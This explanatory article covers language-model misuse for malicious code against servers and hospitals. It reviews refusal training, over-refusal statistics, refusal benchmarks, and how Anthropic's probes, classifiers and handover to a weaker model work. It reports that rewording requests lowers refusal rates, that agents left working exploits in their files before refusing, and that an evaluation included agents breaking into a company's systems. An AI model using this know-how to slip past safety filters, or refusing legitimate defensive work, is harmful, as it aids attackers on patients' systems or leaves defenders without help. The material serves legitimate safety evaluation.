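# Misuse of language models to write malicious code against servers and hospital systems

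## How a language model turns an instruction into code, and where refusal comes in

A large language model is a computer program that responds to a user's text by producing more text, one small piece at a time. Software is also written as text, and the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write it readily. Some users have asked them for malicious code, which is software meant to break into, spy on, steal from or damage a computer system without permission. Hospitals are among the victims of attacks involving language models.

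The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects official definitions of malicious code, and most of them define it by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. At a hospital, for example, outsiders could read the data, the data could become incorrect, or staff could be unable to use the system when they need it.

Exfiltration means copying data out of a system without permission. The hospital still has its own copy and can keep treating patients, so the harm falls first on the people whose records the thief now has. The thief can threaten to publish their diagnoses, which nobody can replace the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

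Ransomware is malicious code that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Encryption ordinarily protects data; the US Election Assistance Commission's *common cybersecurity terminology* (2017) defines it as changing plain text into ciphertext for security or privacy. When ransomware hits a hospital, the hospital does not have the key, so staff cannot open medication lists, allergy notes, scans or the day's operating schedule. They must work from paper or send patients elsewhere, and patients already on the wards cannot wait for a negotiation to finish.

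A wiper destroys data beyond recovery, even if it displays a ransom demand, so a hospital can't get its records back by paying. It can restore only what it copied elsewhere. Where it has no copies, doctors have to piece together a patient's history from letters, memory and repeated tests.

### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it on text to produce a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, says pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

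During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word; in a program, it might be a bracket or a variable name. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes how doing this on large collections of code teaches a model the syntax, structure and common patterns of programming languages. Many code models also learn to fill in the missing middle of a program from its start and end.

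A base model is trained only to continue text. If it is given the opening lines of a program, it will probably write the rest. If it is given an instruction in English, it may write code, or it may write more instructions, as though the first came from a list of homework exercises.

Developers fix this with instruction tuning. They collect instructions paired with good responses and train the base model to reproduce the responses. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the instruction asks for a function that sorts a list of strings by length, and the response is code that does so. Much of this material comes from other models. In one method, a stronger model expands a small set of human-written tasks into a large one. In another, a model receives real open-source code and writes an instruction that could have led to it.

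Training often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward or a penalty. Code suits this well because a computer can run it. *CodeBoost* (2025) explains that the feedback for coding tasks typically comes from the result of running the code.

These stages teach a model to follow instructions, but they can weaken other abilities. When Chang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of code models, the tuned versions tended to do better on tasks that came with structured guidance in English. The base versions remained better at filling gaps in existing programs.

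The training described so far has not taught the model to take a program's purpose into account. If the task is to empty a folder, a program that does so gets full marks on a test that runs the code and checks the result.

### Where refusal comes in

A refusal is a model's declining to carry out a request, and developers can teach it in much the same way as they teach coding. They add harmful requests to the training examples and pair each with a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that the training minimises:

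$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad D = D_{\text{general}} \cup D_{\text{safe}}$$

Here x is the request, y is the response the developers want, and π is the probability the model gives to each token of that response, given the request and the tokens before it. Less probable tokens add a larger penalty. A token given a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given a 1% chance adds about 4.6. The training set D contains ordinary instructions with their answers and harmful requests with their refusals. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making about 5% of the examples refusals is often sufficient for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful requests.

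Training works the same way without the second part of D, that 5%. The model still learns to answer a request for a program with a program, but it has seen no examples of declining, so it handles a request for destructive code like any other programming task.

The material used in pre-training affects this tendency. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put safety material into the first stage of training instead of leaving it all to the last. They filtered the text, rewrote some harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned others into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines harmful requests, including ones about malware and hacking, gives a reason and, where it can, offers an alternative. With these measures, the success rate of attempts to draw harmful output from their models fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. The models were small, at 1.7 billion parameters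 (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems.

Maini and colleagues started so early because, they argue, later training changes how a model responds without removing the dangerous material it has already learned. In their words, "alignment is *not* unlearning". On this view, a model that refuses to write a wiper may still be able to write one.

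Refusal training can also make models decline legitimate requests, a problem called over-refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace it to cues in the training data. The harmful examples also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to associate that wording with refusal too. A model might therefore refuse to tell an administrator how to kill a frozen process. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points to the template that many safety datasets share, a stock refusal followed by an explanation, which training can tie to the surface wording of a request instead of its meaning.

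Many security requests are hard to judge however they are worded, because they are dual-use. A scan of a network for weaknesses, for example, serves defenders and attackers alike. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training partly for this reason. Earlier ChatGPT models learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the answer instead. The reward, r = h × s, multiplies two scores between 0 and 1, where h measures how helpful the answer is and s measures how well it keeps to the safety policy.

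Because the scores are multiplied, a brilliant answer that gravely breaks the policy gets no reward, and a curt but safe refusal gets little. A refusal that includes an explanation and a harmless alternative can still get a substantial reward, since the helpfulness score counts indirect help. Yuan and colleagues found that the new method produced safer answers to dual-use requests than refusal training did. The policy still calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information is general enough to give to someone else.

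*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training refusal in three open models and cautions against treating current methods as a solved, reliable defence. Companies therefore add other safeguards, such as account checks and classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and can block them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. Some models have little or no refusal training, including the helpful-only versions that companies keep for testing and some open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines.

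### One request, two models

Suppose that someone types one sentence asking for a program that will erase a hospital's patient records.

The first model has had refusal training. It returns a few sentences of English saying that it will not help, that destroying records could injure patients, and that it can help protect or back up such data instead. The request is easy to classify because the harm is explicit in its wording.

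The second model follows instructions and has not learned to refuse any. It returns a program, probably with comments in the code and a paragraph explaining each part. The instruction names an action and a thing to act on, just as a request to delete old photographs from a laptop does, and the model answers both in the same way.

The second user now has a file of code but is still a long way from an attack. In *Hacking with AI*, an Atlantic Council study, Hamin and Scott (2024) divide an attack into phases: gathering information about the target, gaining access, extending that access within the system, achieving the goal, and avoiding detection throughout. Code that erases records helps only with achieving the goal.

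This user has no access to the hospital's network, and a program can erase only the files it can reach. The code is also not known to work on that hospital's systems. The model wrote it without access to them, and code that looks right can fail on a machine set up differently from the one it was written for. The hospital's staff or monitoring software may also notice the intruder and cut the connection before the program has done much.

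A beginner may not be able to tell that the code is faulty. Hamin and Scott asked four people, three of whom had never programmed, to solve hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped the novices reach working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to spot its false or misleading answers. The experiment was tiny and dates from June 2023. Models now write much better code, so faulty output is probably a smaller obstacle.

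A much larger trial, covering the whole task, had similar results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study commissioned by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools, tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder attacks. On the easiest, AI access raised the completion rate of novices by 18 percentage points and that of technically trained participants by 5, though the differences were generally not statistically significant. Refusals played some part, since half of the participants with AI access met at least one. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the strongest models of late 2026.

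Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that assessing a risk requires identifying the hazard, estimating how often it will occur and working out how bad the consequences would be. Testing what a model can do identifies the hazard and helps somewhat in estimating its frequency. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. ChatGPT made fluent emails nearly free from November 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably never what held criminals back. They also allow that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tool, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

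### Chatbots and coding agents

In the example, the second model returned text, as a chatbot does, and the user had to do everything else. If the code fails, a person has to read the error message, give it to the chatbot and try again.

A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and continues on its own. It may use the same model as a chatbot, but the software around the model is different. Developers call this software scaffolding, and it gives the model tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent takes as many steps as it needs or as its limits allow.

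An agent can find out whether its code works, which a chatbot without tools cannot do. But an agent can act only where it has access. For example, an agent on its user's laptop can delete the files on that laptop, but this doesn't give it access to a hospital's systems.

Agents have quickly become better at carrying out long attacks. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described systems that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without human help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed attacks on both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks safely. Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The result shows that an agent can complete a long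 attack, but not how well it would do at breaking in or against defenders who are looking for it.

A failure to refuse is also more serious in an agent. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) observes that a chat model that answers a harmful question returns text, while a coding model that complies can return a program that runs as written, such as a keylogger, which records what a person types. The paper concludes that coding models, and the agents built on them, should meet a higher standard of refusal than general chatbots. It also warns that a single refusal rate, the share of test requests a model declines, does not distinguish a model that will not write a keylogger from one that will not explain how a keylogger works, even though the two have different safety profiles.

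## Tests of whether models refuse to write malicious code

In a refusal test, researchers send the same set of harmful requests to several models. A judge labels each answer, and the researchers calculate each model's refusal rate from the labels. Companies run such tests on their own products, as Anthropic does with its coding agent, Claude Code.

Labelling answers is difficult because many fall between refusal and full compliance. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent 150 security questions from a public forum to eight models and sorted the results into four groups: refusals, partial help that left out the operational part, full compliance, and requests that the provider's system blocked, so that the model wrote nothing.

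Fifty of the questions were ambiguous about purpose or permission. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 30, gave partial help with 10, and refused none. The provider's system blocked the other 10. The model's refusal rate is therefore 0% if only its own refusals count, 20% if blocks also count, and 40% if partial help counts too.

A test can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually automate the judging. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases. According to *CompOrca* (2026), most researchers use a list of thirteen phrases that refusals tend to open with, although others have shown the list to be unreliable. This method would misclassify an answer that apologises and then supplies the code, as well as a refusal in unusual words.

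Language models can accurately judge whether an answer is a refusal. *DDOR* (2026) describes a check in which a small judge model and three human experts labelled the same 400 answers as refusals or not. The model matched the experts' majority on 394.

Deciding whether an answer is harmful is more difficult. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge model that marked 61% to 70% of answers to harmless requests as harmful. On harmful requests, the share of answers it marked as harmful was within one percentage point of the share that were not refusals. The judge was only detecting whether the model had answered, and this was discovered because the test included harmless requests. Including them also prevents a model that refuses everything from getting a perfect score.

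### Thirteen collections of requests

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests released between July 2023 and October 2025. The smallest, JailbreakBench, has 100 entries, about ten of which concern malware or hacking. The largest, CySecBench, has 12,662 entries, which OpenAI models wrote and filtered. For other collections, researchers wrote requests by hand, expanded a few handwritten ones with templates, or worked backwards from malicious programs already in circulation.

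Ransomware, spyware, phishing and information theft each appear in at least seven of the collections. Attacks on firmware (the software built into devices) and other embedded equipment appear in only one or two. Existing refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to whether models would refuse to help attack such equipment, which hospitals rely on heavily.

None of the thirteen reported a Fleiss-type measure of agreement on its refusal labels, which shows how far several judges independently labeling the same items agree beyond chance. Without one, readers can't tell whether another judge would have found the same refusal rate.

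MalwareBench (2025) compared its model judges with three human experts, who graded 300 answers on a four-level scale from irrelevant text to complete malicious code. GPT-4o gave the same grade as the experts about 80% of the time and chose a grade in the same half of the scale about 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini gave the same grade about 67% of the time. Because judges are this inconsistent, a gap of a few points between two tested models may come from the judging.

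RMCBench (2024) was the first benchmark designed specifically to measure resistance to malicious-code requests. It put 473 requests to 11 models, which refused 28.71% of them. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that described the program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied existing code to alter. The overall rate depends on the mix of requests. Roughly six in ten were in words, and with an even split the models would have refused about 26%.

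RedCode, from the same year, tested 19 models as coding agents in three agent frameworks and used antivirus scanning to score the harmful software they wrote. More capable models, such as GPT-4, wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software. A strong model that complies is therefore more dangerous than a weak one that complies, whose program may not work at all, but a refusal rate counts both the same.

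In RedCode, agents rejected risky tasks less often when the instructions were in ordinary language than when they were in code, the reverse of the pattern in RMCBench. The tasks were different, since many of RedCode's required agents to carry out a risky operation on a computer, and neither result is a general rule.

Other collections have produced very different rates. AdvBench contains 520 plainly worded requests, which cover fraud, weapons and disinformation as well as malware. In 2023, models with safety training refused nearly all of them. In MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 60.93% of plain requests, and 39.92% after researchers reworded them to get round refusals. CIRCLE (2025) consists of requests to run code that exhausts a computer's processor, memory or disk. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%.

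These figures do not form a trend because the studies used different requests, models and judges. For that reason, Young and Moody declined to average the results. Most of the models are also long out of date.

### Requests for code and requests for knowledge

Part of the variation comes from whether a request is for a working program or an explanation, a distinction that *Code as a Weapon* illustrated with the keylogger. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, argue for organising tests around this distinction, partly because defenders, students and researchers need explanations of how attacks work and are hindered when models refuse to give them.

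The distinction is not always sharp. Young and Moody classify step-by-step instructions in plain language as knowledge, but a coding agent can turn clear instructions into a program.

Even so, some evidence suggests that models treat the two kinds of request differently. In a companion study of thirteen coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but considerably fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

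The study was unpublished when their review appeared in May 2026, so these numbers carry less weight than those from studies that outsiders can check. Subject matter may also explain some of the gap. The 388 knowledge requests that Young and Moody set aside for such comparisons all come from AdvBench, which covers malware, fraud and weapons. A model may refuse a question about weapons because of the topic, whatever form the answer would take.

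An invented example shows how much the mixture can matter. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 60% of code requests. On a collection that is nine-tenths knowledge, its refusal rate is

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$$

On a collection that is nine-tenths code, it is

$$0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 60\% = 63.5\%$$

The rate has fallen by 28 points even though the model is the same, so someone comparing two models tested on different collections could easily rank the more dangerous one as safer.

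Real collections differ almost as much. *Code as a Weapon* gives the number of code and knowledge requests in several of them. The last column below shows the result of applying the invented model's two rates to those counts.

| Collection | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Invented model's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 60.0% |
| CySecBench (filtered part) | 702 | 1,118 | 81.5% |
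| AdvBench (without four unresolved requests) | 123 | 393 | 86.7% |

The mixture could therefore explain some of the gap between the near-total refusal on AdvBench in 2023 and the 28.71% refusal rate on RMCBench a year later. It cannot explain all of it, because the models tested were also different.

### How far the judges agree

The counts in the table come from a labelling experiment in *Code as a Weapon*, which pools 6,675 requests from eight collections. Five language models acted as judges and labelled each request as code or knowledge, and the label that at least three chose became the official one. The judges never saw a model's answers to the requests, so the experiment does not fill the gap that Young and Moody found in refusal labels.

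The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa. For each request, the calculation begins with the share of pairs of judges who agree:

$$P_i = \frac{a_i^2 + b_i^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of judges, a is the number who chose "code" and b is the number who chose "knowledge". Five judges form ten pairs. If all five agree, P is 1. If they split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree and P is 0.6. A split of three to two gives 0.4.

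Kappa then compares the average of these values, P<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement that chance would produce, P<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_{\text{code}}^2 + p_{\text{knowledge}}^2$$

The two values of p are the shares of all votes that went to each label. Two judges who voted at random in those proportions would agree with probability P<sub>e</sub>. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

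Average agreement across the experiment was 0.904. About 71% of the votes were for code, so chance agreement would be about 0.59. Kappa is therefore 0.767, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

Kappa collapses when nearly all the items belong to one class. The 160 requests from RedCode show this clearly. All five judges chose "code" for 100 of them, and four of the five did so for the other 60. Average agreement was (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.85. But 92.5% of all the votes were for code, so chance agreement was 0.925² + 0.075², or about 0.861. That gives

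$$\kappa = \frac{0.850 - 0.861}{1 - 0.861} \approx -0.08$$

The negative kappa means that the judges agreed less often than chance would predict, even though the majority chose the same label every time. The judges chose "code" so often that judges voting at random in the same proportions would also have agreed on most requests. Chance agreement was therefore close to perfect agreement, and the 60 dissenting votes were enough to bring the judges' actual agreement below chance.

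Four of the eight collections had this problem. *Code as a Weapon* recommends reporting raw agreement alongside kappa or instead of it in such cases. The same applies to refusal labels when a model refuses almost everything or almost nothing.

A second check compared the labels with those from a different panel. In Young and Moody's earlier round, five commercial models had labelled 3,133 of the requests, with a kappa of 0.876. The two panels agreed on 94.45% of them. Both panels included Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from Alibaba, but *Code as a Weapon* states that they had no judge in common and on that basis treats the agreement as strong evidence that the distinction is real. The other four judges were different, so the check still has value, though it is less independent than the paper claims.

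A content filter blocked 123 requests before they reached one of the five judge models in the later panel, so that model did not label them. Of these requests, 115 came from AdvBench. The other four judges' labels were enough to settle most of the 123 cases.

No people labelled requests in either round. Human labels would be a useful check, but they also vary. Young and Moody cite a study by Movva and colleagues of conversational safety ratings, in which GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater.

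### Results on models of 2026

Newer tests tend to include legitimate requests to measure over-refusal too. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 cases of vulnerable software. Each case had three separate tasks: finding and explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real), and writing an exploit, which uses the flaw to achieve something such as unauthorised access.

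Proofs of concept fall between explanations and exploits, and they are hard to classify because defenders use them to confirm a problem and attackers can build on them. Three security experts rated how close each one would bring an attacker to a working attack. Saebo and colleagues counted all 430 explanations and the 157 lower-rated proofs of concept as safe. They counted the other 273 proofs of concept and all 430 exploits as risky.

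Seven of the ten models were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a company's service. Five of these, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request. These five also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests.

Saebo and colleagues combine the two results in a score they call refusal quality:

$$Q = \text{share of safe requests accepted} + \text{share of risky requests refused} - 1$$

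A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or accepts everything, and a perfect model scores 1. A fixed rule of accepting all explanations and refusing all proofs of concept and exploits would score 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It followed that rule almost exactly, but also refused five of the explanations.

None of the models distinguished well between more and less dangerous proofs of concept. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk group but only 75.8% of the higher-risk group. The boundary is open to dispute, however. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although they agreed on whether something was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

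The three open-weight models refused almost no requests. Of the 1,290 sent to each, GLM 5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten.

For the closed models, 99.5% of the recorded refusals came from the providers' content filters or from an automatic switch to another model. A test of a commercial service therefore measures the whole service and reveals little about what the underlying model would refuse without the filters.

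Over-refusal has already hindered defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, and that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead.

Models complied much more often with the forum questions in Yang and colleagues' test. Eight models were each given a balanced subset of 75 questions, with 25 benign, 25 ambiguous and 25 high-risk. They complied in full with 199 of 200 benign requests, 144 of 200 ambiguous ones and 102 of 200 high-risk ones. The high-risk questions sought capabilities that could directly enable, for example, break-ins, malware or exfiltration.

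GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests. It refused every proof-of-concept and exploit task in *CyberDualEval*, which required an agent to attack a particular piece of software, but it complied in full with 30 of the 50 ambiguous forum questions. These were single questions, many of which a worried administrator might ask, so a refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret without a description of the requests.

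GPT-5.6 Sol was also the main judge of the forum answers, including its own, which is a weakness in the design. But three experts reviewed 200 of the labels without seeing the judge's verdicts and, after discussion, confirmed them all.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model complies. When Yang and colleagues preceded each ambiguous question with an invented exchange in which the assistant had already refused that question twice, full compliance fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Most tests present each request in a new conversation, so they don't measure such effects.

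*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) lists healthcare, along with government, power grids and transport, among the settings in which a model should always refuse to help with offensive security work. In its tests, refusals depended almost entirely on the wording of the user's request and hardly at all on the setting in which the agent was working. An agent that refuses a request to attack a hospital may therefore be reacting to the wording, and may not recognise a hospital's network when it is inside one.

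A blanket rule would also have drawbacks, since hospitals need people to test their defences. According to the paper, a model cannot reliably verify whether a user has permission.

### Whether the code works and whether anyone would use it

A refusal test can count an answer as compliance without anyone running the code. Yang and colleagues, for example, state that their label for full compliance means the model supplied the capability, and that they did not check whether the code worked.

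JAWS-Bench (2025) tested coding agents on a set of requests from RMCBench. The agents accepted 61% on average, but only 27% resulted in code that ran from start to finish. Code that runs without errors can still fail to do any damage. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably produce working code more often.

The opposite error is possible with agents, which can do a lot of work before they stop. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a service refused a task after the agent had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files, eight with Claude Opus 4.8 and four with GPT-5.6 Terra. A refusal test would count all 12 as successes for safety. Later models usually stopped much sooner, and GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in 863 of 865 cases. To find out whether code works, researchers need a separate kind of test in which they run it against a target.

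The tests also do not show whether anyone would use the code. Researchers choose requests to cover many types of attack or to probe a boundary, not to sample what people type, so a ransomware request that nobody would send counts as much as one that criminals send every day. Yang and colleagues started from questions that real people had asked, but selected equal numbers of benign, ambiguous and high-risk ones, so even their results do not show how common each kind is.

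The tests also leave out who is making the request. A curious student and an intruder with access to a hospital's network might type the same sentence, but the model's answer would matter far more in the intruder's case. Someone who meets a refusal can also try a different model, so the most permissive model available to them may matter more than the average refusal rate across the models tested. In *CyberDualEval*, one freely downloadable model refused nothing.

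## What commercial chatbots refuse now

When a customer asks a commercial chatbot for malicious code, the model may refuse, or a filter may stop the request. The company may also allow a request from one account and block the same request from another. Anthropic reports on the model and the filters separately in its system cards, documents it publishes with each major model to describe the model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

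### The model without its filters

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a test in which the company gave the model 122 prompts inside its coding agent, Claude Code. Half of them broke Anthropic's usage policy, for example by asking for malware, code that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic, or software that monitors people without their consent. The other 61 were sensitive but permitted, such as requests to run tools that map a network, test websites for weaknesses, or analyse the results of a penetration test, an authorised attack that shows an organisation where its defences fail.

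Anthropic ran each prompt ten times without the live service's extra safeguards. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious runs and helped with 99.82% of the permitted ones. Out of 610 runs of each kind, it failed to refuse about 67 malicious runs and failed to help with about one permitted run. These counts are approximate because no whole number out of 610 gives exactly 89.00%.

Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, refused 92.37% of the malicious runs and helped with 91.55% of the permitted ones. It let through about 20 fewer malicious runs than Opus 5 but failed to help with about 50 more permitted ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests it should help with.

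Small differences in these figures mean little. Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced, refused 89.42% of the malicious runs, two or three more than Opus 5. Repeating each prompt ten times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but adds no new kinds of request. If a model switched from always refusing one of the 61 prompts to always complying with it, its refusal rate would fall by 1.6 percentage points.

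The standard error gives a rough idea of the uncertainty:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here p is the refusal rate and n is the number of independent observations. If all 610 runs were independent, a rate of 89% would have a standard error of 1.3 points. If the ten runs of a prompt always came out the same way, there would be only 61 independent observations, and the standard error would be 4.0 points. The true value is probably somewhere in between. The gap of less than half a point between the two Opus models is therefore well within sampling error, and even the three-point gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 could be chance. The eight-point gap on permitted requests is harder to attribute to chance, since it amounts to about five whole prompts.

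Changes to the test can matter more than differences between models. Anthropic ran an updated version of the coding test for its next *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, which covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two are the same model, which Anthropic sells to everyone as Fable, with strict filters, and offers to customers it has vetted as Mythos, with looser ones. The test again left out the filters, so the result for Mythos 5.1 describes the model behind both products.

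| Model | Malicious runs refused, July | Permitted runs helped, July | Malicious runs refused, September | Permitted runs helped, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | – | – |
| Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 90.3% | 98.4% |

In the September results, Opus 5 failed to refuse about 100 malicious runs, up from 67 in July, and Sonnet 5 was much more helpful with permitted requests. Anthropic attributes these changes to its updates to the evaluation. The update moved Opus 5's refusal rate by 5.4 points, more than the largest gap between any two models in July, which was 3.4 points. A reader who compared one model's figure from the July card with another's from the September card could easily rank them wrongly.

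The ranking also depends on the task. On the coding prompts in the September card, Mythos 5.1 refused more often than Opus 5. In another test in the same card, the models operated a computer and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%.

A model's behaviour also depends on where a customer uses it. On its chat website, claude.ai, Anthropic adds standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Developers who connect their own software to the model don't get these instructions by default. Anthropic tested Opus 5 both ways on single requests covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 96.34% of the harmful requests without the instructions and 98.54% with them, so the instructions cut harmful responses by more than half. They also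 raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 0.09% to 0.47%.

Anthropic's reviewers found that Opus 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to explain why a request was a problem instead of flatly declining it. This makes a refusal more useful to someone with a legitimate purpose. But the longer answers sometimes contained more operational detail than they should have, so a response can count as a refusal and still include information that could help an attacker.

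### The filters around the model

Anthropic adds two more cybersecurity checks on the live service. The first is a probe, which looks for patterns that suggest cyber misuse in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The probe needs little extra computing because the model computes the activations anyway, and Anthropic uses it to screen all traffic.

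The second check is a classifier that examines only the conversations the probe flags. The classifier is itself a language model, and running a second language model on every conversation would be slow and expensive. Whether the service blocks a flagged conversation depends on both the probe's result and the classifier's.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on example conversations that break its rules and on simulated attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by agents because these could enable large-scale abuse.

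The filters block malicious requests that the model has learned to refuse, as well as dual-use work if Anthropic judges that the skills involved are more useful to attackers than to defenders. They might therefore block a request that the model would otherwise help with. For example, testing websites for weaknesses was among the permitted requests in the coding test, but on the live service a filter might treat it as penetration testing, which Anthropic blocks for ordinary users.

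Ordinary users also may not use the chatbots to write exploits. The filters should allow secure coding, repairs to known flaws, defensive configuration, and containing and responding to an attack. If ransomware has just encrypted a hospital's records, the hospital should therefore be able to get help with recovery, provided the classifier identifies the work as defensive.

Searching for unknown flaws is harder to classify. Anthropic distinguishes between source code, the form in which programmers write software, and compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Developers normally have the source code of their own products, so a search of source code is more likely to be defensive. Attackers often have only the binary. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 let ordinary users search for flaws in source code but not in binaries. Fable 5, which came out in June, blocked both.

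This rule is a reasonable guide to intent, but it will sometimes be wrong. Hospitals buy much of their software, including what runs on medical devices, and usually receive only the compiled version. The filter may therefore misclassify a hospital security team as an attacker when the team wants to check a product before connecting it to the network. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

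More capable models have stricter filters. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because its cyber skills were well below those of Mythos 5. Opus 5, which came closer to Mythos 5, has filters like Fable 5's. For Fable 5.1, which was stronger still, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 and accepted that the filters would block more legitimate work.

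Anthropic's tests suggest that its filters catch nearly all openly harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on the company's collection of harmful cyber examples. SC Media reported a similar result for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in a test without attempts to evade them. But Anthropic chose the examples in both tests, and a filter can do better on the kinds of requests its developers anticipated than on others.

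### When a weaker model answers

According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can be set either to refuse a flagged request or to pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user about the switch.

Opus 4.8 then treats the request like any other. It may refuse, but if the filter misjudged an innocent request, the user will probably get a useful answer. The handover limits how capable a model can help with risky work, but it doesn't determine whether any model will help.

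In the September card, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all of its tests of cyber skill. Opus 4.8 therefore did the tasks in Fable 5.1's place, and the results were almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8's own. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 with its classifiers gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 did. This conclusion depends on the classifiers working, since the underlying model is much more capable than Opus 4.8.

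Handing a request to another model also complicates refusal tests. *CyberDualEval*, the test by Saebo and colleagues, counted such a switch as a refusal by the first model. That fairly describes what the first model did, but the customer may still have received an answer.

How often this happens depends on the work. Anthropic said in its June launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate was far higher in a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. Fable 5 handed over 60% of its runs in that test, while Fable 5.1 handed over 23% of all its runs and roughly half of its coding runs. The test results are a poor guide to ordinary use, which involves far fewer planted attacks, but they suggest that the newer filters are more selective.

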